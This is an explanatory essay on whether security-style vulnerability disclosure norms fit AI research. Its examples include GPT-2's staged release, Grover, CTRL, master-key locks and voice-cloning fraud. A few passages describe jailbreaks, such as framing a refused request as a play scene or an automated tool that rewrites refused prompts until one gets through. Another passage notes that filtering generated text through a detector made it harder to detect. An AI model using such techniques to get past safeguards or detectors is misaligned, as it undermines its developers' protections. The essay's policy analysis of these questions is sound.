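# Where the software vulnerability disclosure analogy breaks down for AI research

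## How software flaws are disclosed, and what AI researchers publish

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling others about a security flaw in software. Whoever finds a flaw has to decide whom to tell, when, and in how much detail, because the same facts help both the people who could repair the software and those who want to break into it. After decades of argument, security researchers have mostly settled on warning the company that makes the software, giving it some time to produce a repair, and then publishing.

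AI researchers face a decision that looks similar, since a new technique or model can help both people who want to misuse it and people trying to prevent misuse. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) traced how the vocabulary of software security entered AI after February 2019, when OpenAI held back its text generator GPT-2. Judging whether AI researchers were right to borrow that vocabulary requires knowing how security disclosure works and what AI researchers publish.

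### One flaw from discovery to repair

Suppose a small company sells a program that dental clinics use to store X-ray images. The steps below follow *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled reports of software flaws since 1988.

A researcher feeds the program a deliberately damaged image file, and it crashes. After a week, she can shape the damage so that the clinic's server runs commands she chooses. She has found a vulnerability, a condition in a system that lets someone violate its security policy. The policy can be implicit. Nobody at the company wrote down that an image must not take over the server, but everyone assumed it. Her damaged file is an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. She made it to prove that the problem is real, but a thief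 could use it to copy patient records. She could also do nothing at this point, which CERT/CC treats as a legitimate choice. It describes everything that follows as people who know about the flaw repeatedly asking themselves what to do with the knowledge and who else needs it.

She cannot repair the clinics' copies herself, so she reports the flaw to the vendor, the company or maintainer able to change the product. On the company's website she looks for a file called security.txt, which gives a contact address for such reports. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recommends such a file in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written with partner agencies from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain. She also checks whether the company promises "safe harbour", meaning that it will treat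 good-faith testing as authorised and will not sue. Researchers have faced legal threats for this kind of work, so the promise affects whether they report at all.

If nobody answers, she can turn to a coordinator, a third party that passes on reports and mediates between the two sides. Coordinators also help when a flaw affects many vendors or when the finder and vendor disagree about how serious it is. CERT Polska, the Polish response team, took over the disclosure of two flaws in the Windows version of Ollama, a program for running language models on a personal computer, according to The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026).

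In the dental case the company does answer. CISA and its partners suggest replying within a set time, such as two or three business days. The vendor's security staff then triage the report. They open the file on a test machine, confirm what it does, and decide how urgent the repair is relative to other pending work. They do this because some reports are too vague to reproduce and others describe problems the developers already know about. If the company runs a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders who report flaws under set rules, it may also pay the researcher for a confirmed report.

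Next the developers write a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. They should also look for the same mistake elsewhere in the program, since programmers tend to repeat mistakes. Because a patch can take time, the vendor may offer a mitigation first. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which makes the flaw less harmful but leaves the code in place. Here the mitigation might be a filter that blocks image files arriving from outside the clinic. The developers send the draft patch to the researcher, who tries to get around it.

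Both sides keep the flaw secret while they work. This period is called the embargo, and it is meant to keep attackers from learning about the flaw before the clinics have a patch. But as CISA and its partners point out, a criminal may find the same flaw independently, and each extra person who knows the secret makes a leak more likely. Embargoes therefore usually have a deadline. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the centre publishes 45 days after the first report whether or not a patch exists, though it moves the date for active attacks, for unusually serious or trivial threats, and for flaws that can't be fixed without changing an established technical standard.

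Suppose the dental company has its patch ready on day 38. Before releasing it, the company obtains a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a public serial number for the vulnerability. Without this number, the researcher, the company and the clinic's IT contractor might describe the flaw in three different ways without realising they mean the same one. Automated scanners can also use CVE identifiers. In an example from Spring and colleagues, a scanner that detects version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server can look up that this version has CVE-2017-9788 and flag it for an update.

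On the agreed day the vendor releases the patch, and the vendor and the researcher each publish an advisory. The advisories tell customers which versions have the flaw, how bad it is and what to do, and usually credit the finder. Publishing is useful even once a patch exists, because customers put off updates they see no reason to install. Vendors sometimes repair a flaw and leave it out of the release notes. CISA and its partners advise against these "silent fixes", citing CERT's observation that far fewer customers install them.

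The clinics aren't protected until the people running the program, whom CERT/CC calls deployers, install the patch. If the vendor hosted the program as an online service, it could update every customer at once, but clinics with their own servers have to act one by one, and some will be slow. This last step can take months. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) describes a flaw in Ray, an open-source framework for spreading machine-learning work over many computers. The flaw became public in November 2025, and version 2.52.0 of Ray removes it. In August 2026 attackers were still exploiting it, and CISA gave US federal agencies three days to deal with it.

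### Secrecy, publication and the compromise between them

The oldest custom is non-disclosure, in which the finder tells nobody or only the vendor, because attackers cannot use a flaw they never hear about. Vendors also want to avoid bad press and protect trade secrets. In a milder version, the vendor privately warns its customers, which is hard for open-source or very widely used software. Bruce Schneier's *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001) recalls that secrecy was normal in the early years of computer networks. After 1988, CERT collected reports and alerted vendors, but it published only once a fix was available, so vendors had no reason to hurry. Many flaws stayed open for years, and some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to go public. It is hard to know how often secrecy succeeded. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* notes that data on non-disclosure are scarce because the flaws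 are hidden by definition, so the failures that came to light may not be typical.

Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything about a flaw, typically including a working exploit, and sometimes without warning the vendor. The practice grew out of frustration with vendors who ignored private reports. Schneier, a security specialist and one of its best-known defenders, argued in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007) that a flaw mostly hurts a product's users, so the vendor treats it as a public relations problem. Users who want a patch therefore have to make the publicity worse. Announcing a flaw without the details had not been enough, because companies called it "theoretical" and carried on. Full-disclosure advocates also argued that attackers had sometimes known about a flaw for months before the vendor did, and that outsiders need example code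 to check whether a patch works.

Opponents argued that this armed criminals. Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, made the case in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001), after a year of damaging computer worms, programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves. He cited five, including Code Red and Nimda. Researchers had published step-by-step instructions for exploiting every vulnerability they used, and the worms' creators had copied the techniques, in some cases down to the file names and the exploit code. Culp also doubted that publication prompted anyone to act. Vendors had released patches well before the worms appeared, sometimes a year before, but few customers had installed them.

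Culp's evidence that attackers copied published exploits is hard to dismiss, but it is weaker evidence about timing. The patches already existed, so a longer embargo would not have stopped these worms. Withholding the exploit code might have slowed the worms' writers, and faster installation of the patches would have protected the victims. In his 2001 reply, Schneier conceded a good deal to Culp. He agreed that distributing easy-to-use exploits was irresponsible, wanted vendors to get a few weeks' notice, and opposed publishing flaws in critical systems that nobody could easily repair, such as air traffic control. But he rejected a return to secrecy because he expected vendors to go back to doing nothing.

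Most of the field adopted a compromise called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or a deadline. It used to be called "responsible disclosure". Microsoft dropped that name in *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), hoping to end a quarrel that was hindering cooperation. CERT/CC also prefers the newer term, because vendors thought it irresponsible to publish without a patch, while finders thought it irresponsible to take so long to produce one. The compromise also depends on the threat of publication. Schneier observed that a vendor who expects publication will behave almost as well as one whose flaw has already been published, but only while the threat is credible.

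Organizations that use the same name for their disclosure policies disagree about what should happen when the vendor is late with a fix. Microsoft wrote in 2010 that disclosing a flaw before a fix was likely to be best only when attacks were already under way, and that the disclosure should then focus on mitigations and workarounds. It took this position because, over ten years, it had seen exploitation become significantly more likely once details were public. CERT/CC, with its 45-day rule, gives more weight to the pressure that a fixed date creates. Limited disclosure is a middle course in which the finder tells users enough to protect themselves but withholds the exploit code while the vendor finishes the fix. After nearly three decades of such cases, Householder, Wassermann and colleagues (2017), in the first edition of *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, concluded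 that many of these questions have no single right answer.

### Four things an AI publication may contain

Software vulnerability disclosure deals only with flaws in products. AI researchers publish a wider range of things, including ordinary bugs in AI software, flaws in trained models, advances in what AI can do, and tools for attacking models. Much of the confusion in the debate comes from treating them all as "AI research", so it helps to compare each with software flaws separately.

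An ordinary bug is a programming mistake that happens to be in software used for AI. vLLM, a program that runs large language models and delivers their answers to users, had one in its image handling. According to *CVE-2026-22778*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, an invalid image made vLLM return an error message that revealed a memory address. Operating systems scatter programs around memory so that attackers have to guess where things are, and this leak cut the number of guesses from 4 billion to about eight. An attacker could combine the leak with a second bug, in an image decoder, to run code on the server. The maintainers fixed the leak in version 0.14.1. The language model played no part in the mistake, and the case resembles that of the dental program.

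A model flaw is behaviour of a trained AI model that is unwanted and breaks its developer's stated or implied policy. The plainest example is a jailbreak, an input that makes a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. For instance, a chatbot that refuses to explain how to pick a particular lock might explain it when the request is written as a scene from a play. The code is working correctly, and the flaw is in what the model learned. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI flaw in nearly the same words that CERT/CC uses for a vulnerability, except that the policy can concern safety and other undesirable effects as well as security. A single wrong answer is not necessarily a flaw. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) has a separate category for errors, including one-off mistakes within the rate that people already expect of the model.

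A capability advance is a method, result or set of weights that lets AI systems do something they could not do before, or do it more cheaply. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without repeating the training. One example is Grover, a text generator from the University of Washington. It worked as intended, but it had an obvious potential for misuse because its makers had designed it to write fake news, in order to study the threat and help build defences. Shevlane and Dafoe recount that Grover's makers published the research with the dataset and the code for building the model, gave the larger weights to researchers who asked by email, and released those weights to everyone several months later.

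The effects of publishing also depend on how much of an advance the researchers release. Readers can learn from a bare result that something is possible, and from a detailed method how to do it. If the model's weights are released too, readers don't have to do that work themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe expect less skilled attackers and defenders to have trouble using a paper that comes without code or tools. They add that such a paper often prompts other people to do the work that makes it easy to use.

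The remaining kind is a tool that attacks models. For example, a free program might take a question a chatbot refuses, rewrite it in thousands of ways, send each version to the chatbot and keep the ones that get an answer. The chatbot's developer could run it every night to find weak spots before the public does, but someone who has no idea how to write a jailbreak could also use it to get the forbidden answers. Software security has long had offensive tools like this, which their authors publish for testing defences. Schneier thought the danger from a flaw jumps by orders of magnitude once an automatic attack tool appears, because attackers then need no skill. He also granted that most such tools have good uses as well as bad.

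The software analogy fits these four kinds to different degrees. Spring and colleagues, most of whom worked on software security at Carnegie Mellon, saw no difficulty in handling ordinary bugs in machine-learning libraries through existing channels, and gave a memory error in Google's TensorFlow as an example. For flaws in learning algorithms and trained models, they relied on a thought experiment, asking what would change if such flaws received CVE identifiers. The boundaries between the kinds are also unclear. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* lists ProofPudding, a case from 2019, as the first CVE for a problem caused by a machine-learning model. A single paper can also contain several of the four kinds. A report of a new jailbreak may describe the flaw in a particular chatbot, explain a general method for finding similar flaws, and link to a program that searches for them. The chatbot's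 developer might block that jailbreak within days, but the method and the program would remain available for use on other models.

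## The case for publishing AI results as security researchers publish bugs

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) pointed to computer security as a field that AI researchers could learn from. Three of them, Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, later co-wrote *Better language models and their implications*, the OpenAI post that announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019.

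OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 8 million web pages, and the model continued whatever text a user gave it. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, it wrote a reasonable passage about half the time. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam, so it published a paper and a much smaller model but withheld the full one. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", cited biotechnology and cybersecurity as fields that had long debated such choices, and admitted that it was not sure it had chosen correctly.

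The larger versions of GPT-2 followed over nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) sets out the timetable. A model's size is measured in parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights.

| Month in 2019 | Largest public version | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper and code for generating text |
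| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A report, and a template contract for sharing models with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector |

OpenAI borrowed the name of the security practice but only loosely followed its procedure. It released GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest version to the largest, rather than warning a vendor first. Everyone got a weak version at the start, and OpenAI used the months between releases to look for misuse and study detection. Meanwhile, research groups at four institutions studied GPT-2 in partnership with OpenAI. The standard contract imposed a short embargo that required partners to show OpenAI a manuscript 30 days before submitting it, and OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

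By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it released the last version. But its staff had mostly watched public forums, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that misuse by a government or a sophisticated criminal group could have gone undetected.

### The argument for openness

Critics of the delay also argued from security, but from its tradition of full disclosure. The day after the announcement, the machine-learning teaching group fast.ai published *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can exploit before the vendor has had any time to patch it. The post leaves open whether OpenAI should have released the model, and concentrates on the case for release because few people had yet made it thoughtfully.

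Rowan Zellers, a PhD student who worked on Grover, made a fuller case for release in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* (2019). He thought Grover was not yet very dangerous, since it could not maintain human quality over a whole article and a propagandist would need a lot of human labour to keep it on message. He also thought it was easy to replicate, since the largest version cost about $35,000 to train, and a serious adversary would probably train something bigger instead of using his.

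Finally, he argued that defenders needed the model itself. Security researchers practise threat modelling, studying the attacks an adversary might use so they can prepare for them, and Zellers regarded Grover as the best available stand-in for someone generating fake news. He considered letting researchers query the model without seeing its weights, but expected that this would either fail to stop misuse or hinder research on defences. He wrote that trying to lock down prototypes "might amplify rather than prevent threats". His colleague Yejin Choi told GeekWire that "we have to be one step ahead of potential misuse".

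Zellers's argument that the models posed limited danger applied to those of 2019. Current models write long, fluent articles on request, so anyone who repeats his case today has to rely on the arguments that models are cheap to replicate and that defenders need them.

Shevlane and Dafoe recount that Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI's delay in releasing its text generator, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team released a text generator called CTRL in September 2019, he accepted that such models were dangerous but argued that this was a reason for more openness. He wrote that, as in information security research, "it is necessary for these tools to be accessible" so that researchers can expose malicious uses and guard against them.

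CTRL, a language model with 1.63 billion parameters, was slightly larger than the full GPT-2 and let people steer it with labels, for example by asking for a one-star product review. Its developers released every trained version at once. *CTRL* (2019) appealed to openness and replicability as principles of science, and argued that voluntary moratoriums had a poor record of controlling technologies with many uses. As precautions, the developers asked experts at the Partnership on AI, an industry and research group, to review the release, worked through misuse scenarios, and attached a code of conduct that they admitted had no legal force.

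Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, copied GPT-2 to try to show that OpenAI's delay in releasing it was futile. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, reported that the two had no previous experience with language models and that the training would cost about $50,000 in rented computing. On most test sets, their copy predicted text about as well as the original. They published it in August 2019, three months before OpenAI released the full GPT-2. Gokaslan told Shevlane and Dafoe that security researchers often delay publication by only about a month, while OpenAI was taking several. Cohen argued in MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

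Taken together, the arguments for publishing are strong. A well-funded propagandist can train a text generator even if academics withhold theirs, so withholding mainly hinders the honest researchers who would have built defences. Secrets leak anyway, and people who know about a danger can decide how to protect themselves. These are separate claims, though, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

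### Would attackers build it anyway?

The Brown students' copy is good evidence that outsiders could reproduce GPT-2 within months, and by its August update, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. The cost of reproducing it has since fallen steeply.

But none of those groups had yet published a full-size version. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had intended to publish his but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. So people who could copy a model didn't always publish their copy, and persuasion had some effect, at least among researchers.

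Gokaslan and Cohen adapted Grover's published code, kept most of its settings, and used computing power donated by Google. The students would have had a harder job if the Grover team had kept its code private. This weakens the futility argument as a rule for the whole field. A single team can be right that others will publish if it doesn't, but if every team reasons this way, together they release the code that makes withholding look pointless.

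How much publication matters also depends on who the attacker is. A state propaganda agency could easily afford $50,000. The people Solaiman and colleagues saw discussing misuse of GPT-2 on public forums showed little understanding of machine learning, and probably couldn't have trained a model even with the money. But they might have used one that someone else had trained and given a simple interface, so publication makes more difference to them than to the well-funded adversary in Zellers's argument.

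### Do defenders need the attack?

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) tested this with their model Grover in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*. They took articles published in April 2019, after Grover's training data ended. For 10,000 of them, they kept the headline and other details and had Grover write a new body. They added another 10,000 genuine articles, trained detectors on half of the combined set, and held back 8,000 articles for the final test. Detectors had to decide whether a human or a machine had written each article, so guessing would score 50%.

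The largest Grover, adapted as a detector, classified 92% of the articles correctly when a Grover of the same size had written the fakes. The best of the other detectors classified 70% correctly, although the paper's abstract gives 73%. Zellers and colleagues concluded that Grover was the best defence against its own fakes, and that developers should therefore release strong generators.

Some of that advantage came from size. The largest Grover had 1.5 billion parameters, while none of its rivals had more than 355 million. Among detectors with roughly 350 million, Grover scored 79.5%, GPT-2 70.1%, and BERT, a Google model built to analyse text, 68.0%, so Grover's lead was about 9 percentage points instead of 21. The detector also started from an earlier saved copy of the model that wrote the fakes, which a real defender will rarely have.

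Another part of the experiment supports openness better. It covers the case where a defender has caught only a few articles from a new adversary. A detector trained on 16 to 256 articles from the largest Grover, with no other machine-written examples, did little better than guessing. Adding articles from a smaller Grover to its training set raised accuracy to around 78%. So a public generator can help defenders against a stronger private one.

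But a public detector helps attackers too. Shevlane and Dafoe report that when Grover's makers used the detector to filter Grover's output, the articles that got through were harder to detect. Training the detector on many of these articles countered this, but a defender would have to collect them first. Zellers and colleagues found that a related filtering method did not work well on very long texts, so filtering may be more useful for comments and reviews than for full articles.

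OpenAI's own tests suggest that defenders may not need a generator to detect machine-written text. Solaiman and colleagues built a detector from RoBERTa, a model designed for analysing text and poorly suited to writing it. It identified the full GPT-2's output with about 95% accuracy, and RoBERTa was consistently better at detection than GPT-2 models of the same size. Such a detector is trained on samples of a generator's writing, and OpenAI had already published about 250,000 samples for each version and setting in May. A developer can therefore give defenders much of what they need while keeping the generator private.

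Samples from the original model are less useful for detecting generated text once an attacker has altered the model. In one of OpenAI's tests, detection accuracy fell to 76% after GPT-2 was trained further on Amazon reviews. A defender who has the weights can alter the model in similar ways and prepare for such attacks, which a fixed set of samples doesn't allow. This seems to be the best reason to give defenders the weights, although it doesn't follow that everyone else should have them. Zellers's team at first gave the largest Grover model only to researchers, in more than 30 teams.

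Even the better detectors were far from accurate enough for practical use. OpenAI thought a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9% or more. Suppose a website checks 100,000 articles, and machines wrote 1,000 of them. A detector with 92% accuracy on both kinds would catch 920 of the machine-written articles and wrongly flag 7,920 genuine ones. At 99.9%, it would catch 999 and wrongly flag 99.

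### Does secrecy fail?

Security specialists often say that there is no security through obscurity, meaning that a system is not really safe if its safety depends on keeping its workings secret. But soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, legal scholar Peter Swire (2004) contrasted the two sayings and asked how disclosure could both improve security and harm it. He was announcing his article *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* to the Full Disclosure mailing list.

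Swire answered that the two camps make different assumptions about what attackers and defenders learn. He argued that publishing software code helps defenders more than attackers, because flaws are hard to keep secret anyway and news of a flaw prompts programmers to change the code. By contrast, an army that published a map of its minefield would tell the enemy a great deal and learn little from outsiders.

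The model ranks each factor as high or low instead of giving it a number. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) highlights one factor, *L*, which is how much an attacker learns from each attack. A soldier who steps on a mine learns where that one mine was, but is killed or too badly injured to use the information. Someone attacking a widely sold program can buy a copy, crash it ten thousand times at home and learn a little from each crash. Secrecy protects the minefield for much longer than the program because each attempt to uncover the secret is so dangerous and reveals so little.

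Because these are differences of degree, Swire concluded that there was "no logical or necessary difference between cybersecurity and physical security". Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, called this simply wrong. He pointed out that you would notice if somebody stole your chair, but you might not know if somebody had hacked you. This matters because defenders can't respond to an attack they never notice. But it looks more like another factor to add to Swire's model than a reason to abandon it, because minefields and software could still differ by degree in how visible an attack is.

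A text generator resembles software on *L*, the extent to which attackers learn from previous attacks, because anyone with the weights can privately produce thousands of fake articles and see which ones a detector misses. Swire also argues that disclosure leads somebody to repair the weakness. That argument is harder to apply to AI, and Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that it holds for much of AI research.

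Developers also may not be able to keep a model secret. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). OpenAI did better with GPT-2, releasing the full version on its own schedule. But it had already described the method and released smaller versions, and Solaiman and colleagues accepted that "security through obscurity" could no longer be its strategy, since motivated people could replicate the rest. A developer can sometimes keep a model's weights private for months, but that doesn't prevent others from reproducing the model once the method is published.

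### Can users decide for themselves?

Advocates of full disclosure often say that people should know about a flaw so they can make their own decisions. This is usually realistic for software. A clinic that hears about a flaw in its X-ray program can disconnect the server, block certain files or switch to another product.

The people who use a text generator are often not the people it might harm. CTRL's makers described users as agents of technological change and asked them to think about the consequences of what they generated. But someone who reads a fake restaurant review has made no decision about CTRL and may never have heard of it. Such readers can do little except become more suspicious, as OpenAI said in February 2019 the public would have to.

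Readers were not very good at spotting machine-written text. In research by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell, described by Solaiman and colleagues, people who noticed errors or missing sources in GPT-2's news stories often explained them away because the story sounded plausible. In another study, a tool that highlighted statistically unusual words raised untrained readers' success at spotting machine-written text from 54% to 72%. A warning is more useful when it comes with something people can use, though even with the tool these readers were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

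### What evidence could test the case

Some people believe the public is entitled to know about a danger even when the knowledge doesn't help anyone. That is a judgement about values, and experiments can't settle it. The rest of the case for publication depends on facts that researchers can investigate:

- **Replication by attackers.** How long does it take attackers with different levels of skill and money to reproduce a result, and how much of their speed comes from code that other researchers published?
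- **The needs of defenders.** How much better are defences built with a model's weights than defences built with samples or supervised access, once attackers adapt to them?
- **The life of a secret.** How often do withheld weights leak, and how soon does somebody else discover a withheld method?
- **The use of a warning.** Do the people at risk change what they do after a publication, and does the change protect them?

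## The case that AI results are unlike software bugs

In February 2020 Shevlane and Dafoe argued against treating AI research like a software flaw. They accepted that publishing software flaws often improves security, but thought the reasons might not hold in other fields. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

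### Five factors

In international relations, the "offence-defence balance" is how easy it is to attack compared with defending, and scholars have studied how weapons such as the machine gun affect it. Shevlane and Dafoe apply the term to a piece of knowledge, asking whether attackers or defenders would benefit more if it became public.

Attackers gain little from a publication if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or got it from other attackers anyway, which the framework calls counterfactual possession. Another research group might also publish the same result a month later, but Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this when deciding whether to publish, along with the argument that a paper adds only a little to what is already in print. They think a researcher should instead ask what decision she would want the whole field to make.

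Attackers also need the ability to understand the research and put it to use, which the framework calls absorption and application capacity. Some never read research papers, and others could follow a paper but lack the money or equipment to act on it. Defensive knowledge can also help attackers, since a description of how a detector works makes the detector easier to evade.

The attackers who gain most from a published AI result are skilled enough to use it but not to discover it alone. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill a "Goldilocks zone". Where the zone lies depends on what researchers release. Code and weights extend it to people with less skill or money, while an insight that only a handful of scientists could have had may help even very capable attackers.

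The same two factors apply to defenders. A publication may teach them something or alert them to a danger, but an alert is redundant if they already know. Three more factors affect only the defence:

- **Resources for finding solutions.** How many more people will work on a defence once they have read the publication?
- **Availability of solutions.** Can a superficial change remove the weakness, or is it built into the system? If nobody can remove it, can defenders detect the attack, and would that be enough to stop or deter it?
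- **Cost of spreading a solution.** Can one organisation impose the solution on everyone, or do millions of people have to act?

Shevlane and Dafoe apply these factors to software flaws but only partly to voice cloning. Their definitions are clear enough to compare the two directly, for example by comparing the flaw in the dental clinics' X-ray program with a new method, published with code and weights, for copying someone's voice from a short recording.

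| Factor | Flaw in the X-ray program | Voice-cloning method |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have it anyway? | Quite possibly, since software flaws are plentiful and easier to find than scientific results | Probably not, since few fraudsters could have invented it |
| Can attackers use it? | Yes, if the finder publishes a working exploit | Yes, with the code and weights |
| Would defenders have it anyway? | Not until someone finds this particular flaw | Banks already know that criminals imitate voices, but may not know the method |
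| Will more people work on a defence? | Yes, starting with the vendor's developers | Yes, mainly researchers who build detectors |
| Is there a good solution? | A patch removes the flaw | Detectors catch some fakes, but people still trust voices |
| Is it cheap to spread? | Usually, through a software update | No, if everyone who answers a telephone has to change |

If the clinic's vendor already has a patch, publishing the bug gives attackers something they might have found anyway and gives clinics a reason to install a complete fix. Publishing the voice-cloning method gives fraudsters something most of them could not have made, and the people they call get no complete fix. But it would give fraudsters much less if they could already rent an equally good cloning service.

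### Viruses and uranium

Shevlane and Dafoe use examples from other fields to show that publication can help attackers more than defenders. A paper on how to make a new virus is useful to doctors if it helps them develop a treatment in time. But some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and they point out that there was still no vaccine for HIV. A paper on how to make a virus like that would help an attacker but give doctors little they could use.

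Nuclear research is a more extreme example. If scientists in the 1960s had published everything they knew about uranium enrichment, India and Pakistan would both have become better able to destroy each other's cities, but neither would have become much better at protecting its own, because knowing how to build a centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Some basic facts about the bomb, such as the size of the explosion and the danger of fallout, would have been useful for defence, but governments could learn those without knowing how to enrich uranium. Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge that a country with nuclear weapons can retaliate, which may deter an attack.

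These examples show that the habits of software security would be a bad guide in some fields, but not that AI research is like uranium enrichment. A fake telephone call does far less damage than a nuclear bomb, and a company that loses money to a fake call can change its procedures before the next one. Shevlane and Dafoe's comparison with locks is closer to this kind of everyday crime.

### Matt Blaze and the locksmiths

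Many offices and apartment buildings use master-keyed locks, where each tenant's key opens one door and the caretaker's master key opens all of them. Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher at AT&T Labs, showed that a tenant could work out the master key by testing altered copies of her own key in her own lock. *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (Blaze, 2003) estimated that this typically took fewer than fifty tries, a metal file and fewer than ten blank keys. The method needed little skill and left no evidence.

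Blaze had privately shared the details with lock specialists, police and security researchers since the previous autumn. He went public in January 2003, after seeing evidence that the details were also circulating among criminals. The New York Times ran the story, and locksmiths began sending him angry emails. In *Keep it secret, stupid!*, Blaze (2003) recalled that most of them called him a moron, because everybody already knew the trick, and also irresponsible, because it was too dangerous to publish, and that a few added that it couldn't possibly work.

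The first two complaints are easier to reconcile if "everybody" meant everybody in the trade. In *Re: Master Key Copying Revealed*, Darlington (2003) wrote that the techniques were more than 100 years old and that any locksmith who had taken the trade association's course on master keying knew them. When he was a locksmith, he and others at a Las Vegas convention worked out their hotel's master key from four or five other keys.

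Blaze thought this made the locksmiths' position worse. Some lock designs resisted the attack, but customers who didn't know about the risk had no reason to buy them, and the designs had almost disappeared from the market. Criminals had also learned the attack. *Locks and Full Disclosure* (Schneier, 2003) gives the example of a thief who made a master key to a series of safe-deposit boxes in 1994 and stole $1.5 million in jewels.

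The locksmiths' side had better arguments than those in the angry emails. In the mailing-list thread *Master Key Copying Revealed* (2003), Len Sassaman described the prevailing view in physical security that users are not the best judges of the threats they face. Blaze wrote in the thread that a century should have been long enough to fix the problem, and that computer security had taken from locksmiths the idea of publishing flaws. Bram Cohen (2003), replying to *Keep it secret, stupid!*, asked whether Blaze knew what better locks cost to make, or how common different kinds of break-in were. These are fair questions, because if most burglars break a window, replacing every lock in a building would be a poor use of money.

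Shevlane and Dafoe bring up the master-key case because the problem was so expensive to fix. Blaze could offer "no simple or completely effective countermeasure" short of giving up master keying, and someone would have had to change the locks in each building by hand. But if criminals already knew the technique, customers probably learned more from his paper than thieves did. A building manager who read it could put the keys in a locked cabinet, or choose a safer design for the next building. By Shevlane and Dafoe's own factors, there can be a good case for publishing a flaw that is expensive to fix, provided attackers already know about it.

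### Trusting a familiar voice

Shevlane and Dafoe argue mainly that AI misuse often exploits people's habits instead of faults in a machine. AI systems do things that normally require a human, such as speaking, writing and playing poker. People can therefore misuse them wherever humans deal with each other, including on the telephone, by email, on social media and in online banking.

Their example is a 2019 fraud in which criminals used artificial speech to imitate a company's chief executive over the telephone. The fraud worked because people treat a familiar voice as strong evidence of who is speaking. A programmer can remove a bad line of code without losing anything useful, but people have good reasons for trusting a familiar voice. An employee who demanded proof of identity on every call from a colleague would get little work done. Computer security has a similar problem in getting people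 to choose safe passwords.

Most readers who are warned about generated text can likewise do little except become more suspicious. Shevlane and Dafoe add that constant suspicion is a burden and can make people distrust true information.

A common reply is that defenders can use AI to detect AI. Shevlane and Dafoe have two doubts about this. First, attackers can train their systems to evade a detector, as the filtering of Grover's articles had already suggested. Second, even a good detector might be impractical. To catch the fake chief executive, someone would have to monitor telephone calls, pay for a large amount of computing, and put up with false alarms about genuine conversations.

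They also ask which defenders need the published research. Facebook, for example, employs many AI researchers and has a strong interest in preventing misuse of its platform. It could probably work out the relevant ideas on its own, so publishing them might mainly help attackers. This argument is persuasive for the largest technology companies, but less so for a small bank or an independent researcher who wants to build a detector.

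Even if all of this is right, it covers only part of the decision to publish. Shevlane and Dafoe weigh deliberate misuse against protection from it. They leave out accidents, wider effects such as unemployment, and the ordinary benefits of open science. Publication can speed up research, contribute to economic growth and let outsiders see what laboratories are doing, so a paper that slightly harms security could still be well worth publishing. They say their framework should be only one input to the decision, and they expect the answer to vary from case to case within AI.

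### Voice fraud since 2019

*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) describes an experiment in which three seconds of recorded speech were enough to clone a voice with an 85% match to the original speaker.

The damage this has done is harder to estimate. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center first counted AI-related complaints separately in its report for 2025. According to PPC Land, it received 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, out of $20.9 billion for all complaints. Most of the AI-related losses came from investment fraud. Scams in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in an emergency cost victims just over $5 million. AI-related "business email compromise", in which criminals pose as executives or business partners to redirect company payments, cost about $30 million, including losses from fake emails as well as phone calls. That is about 1% of the $3 billion lost to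 all fraud of this kind, according to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026).

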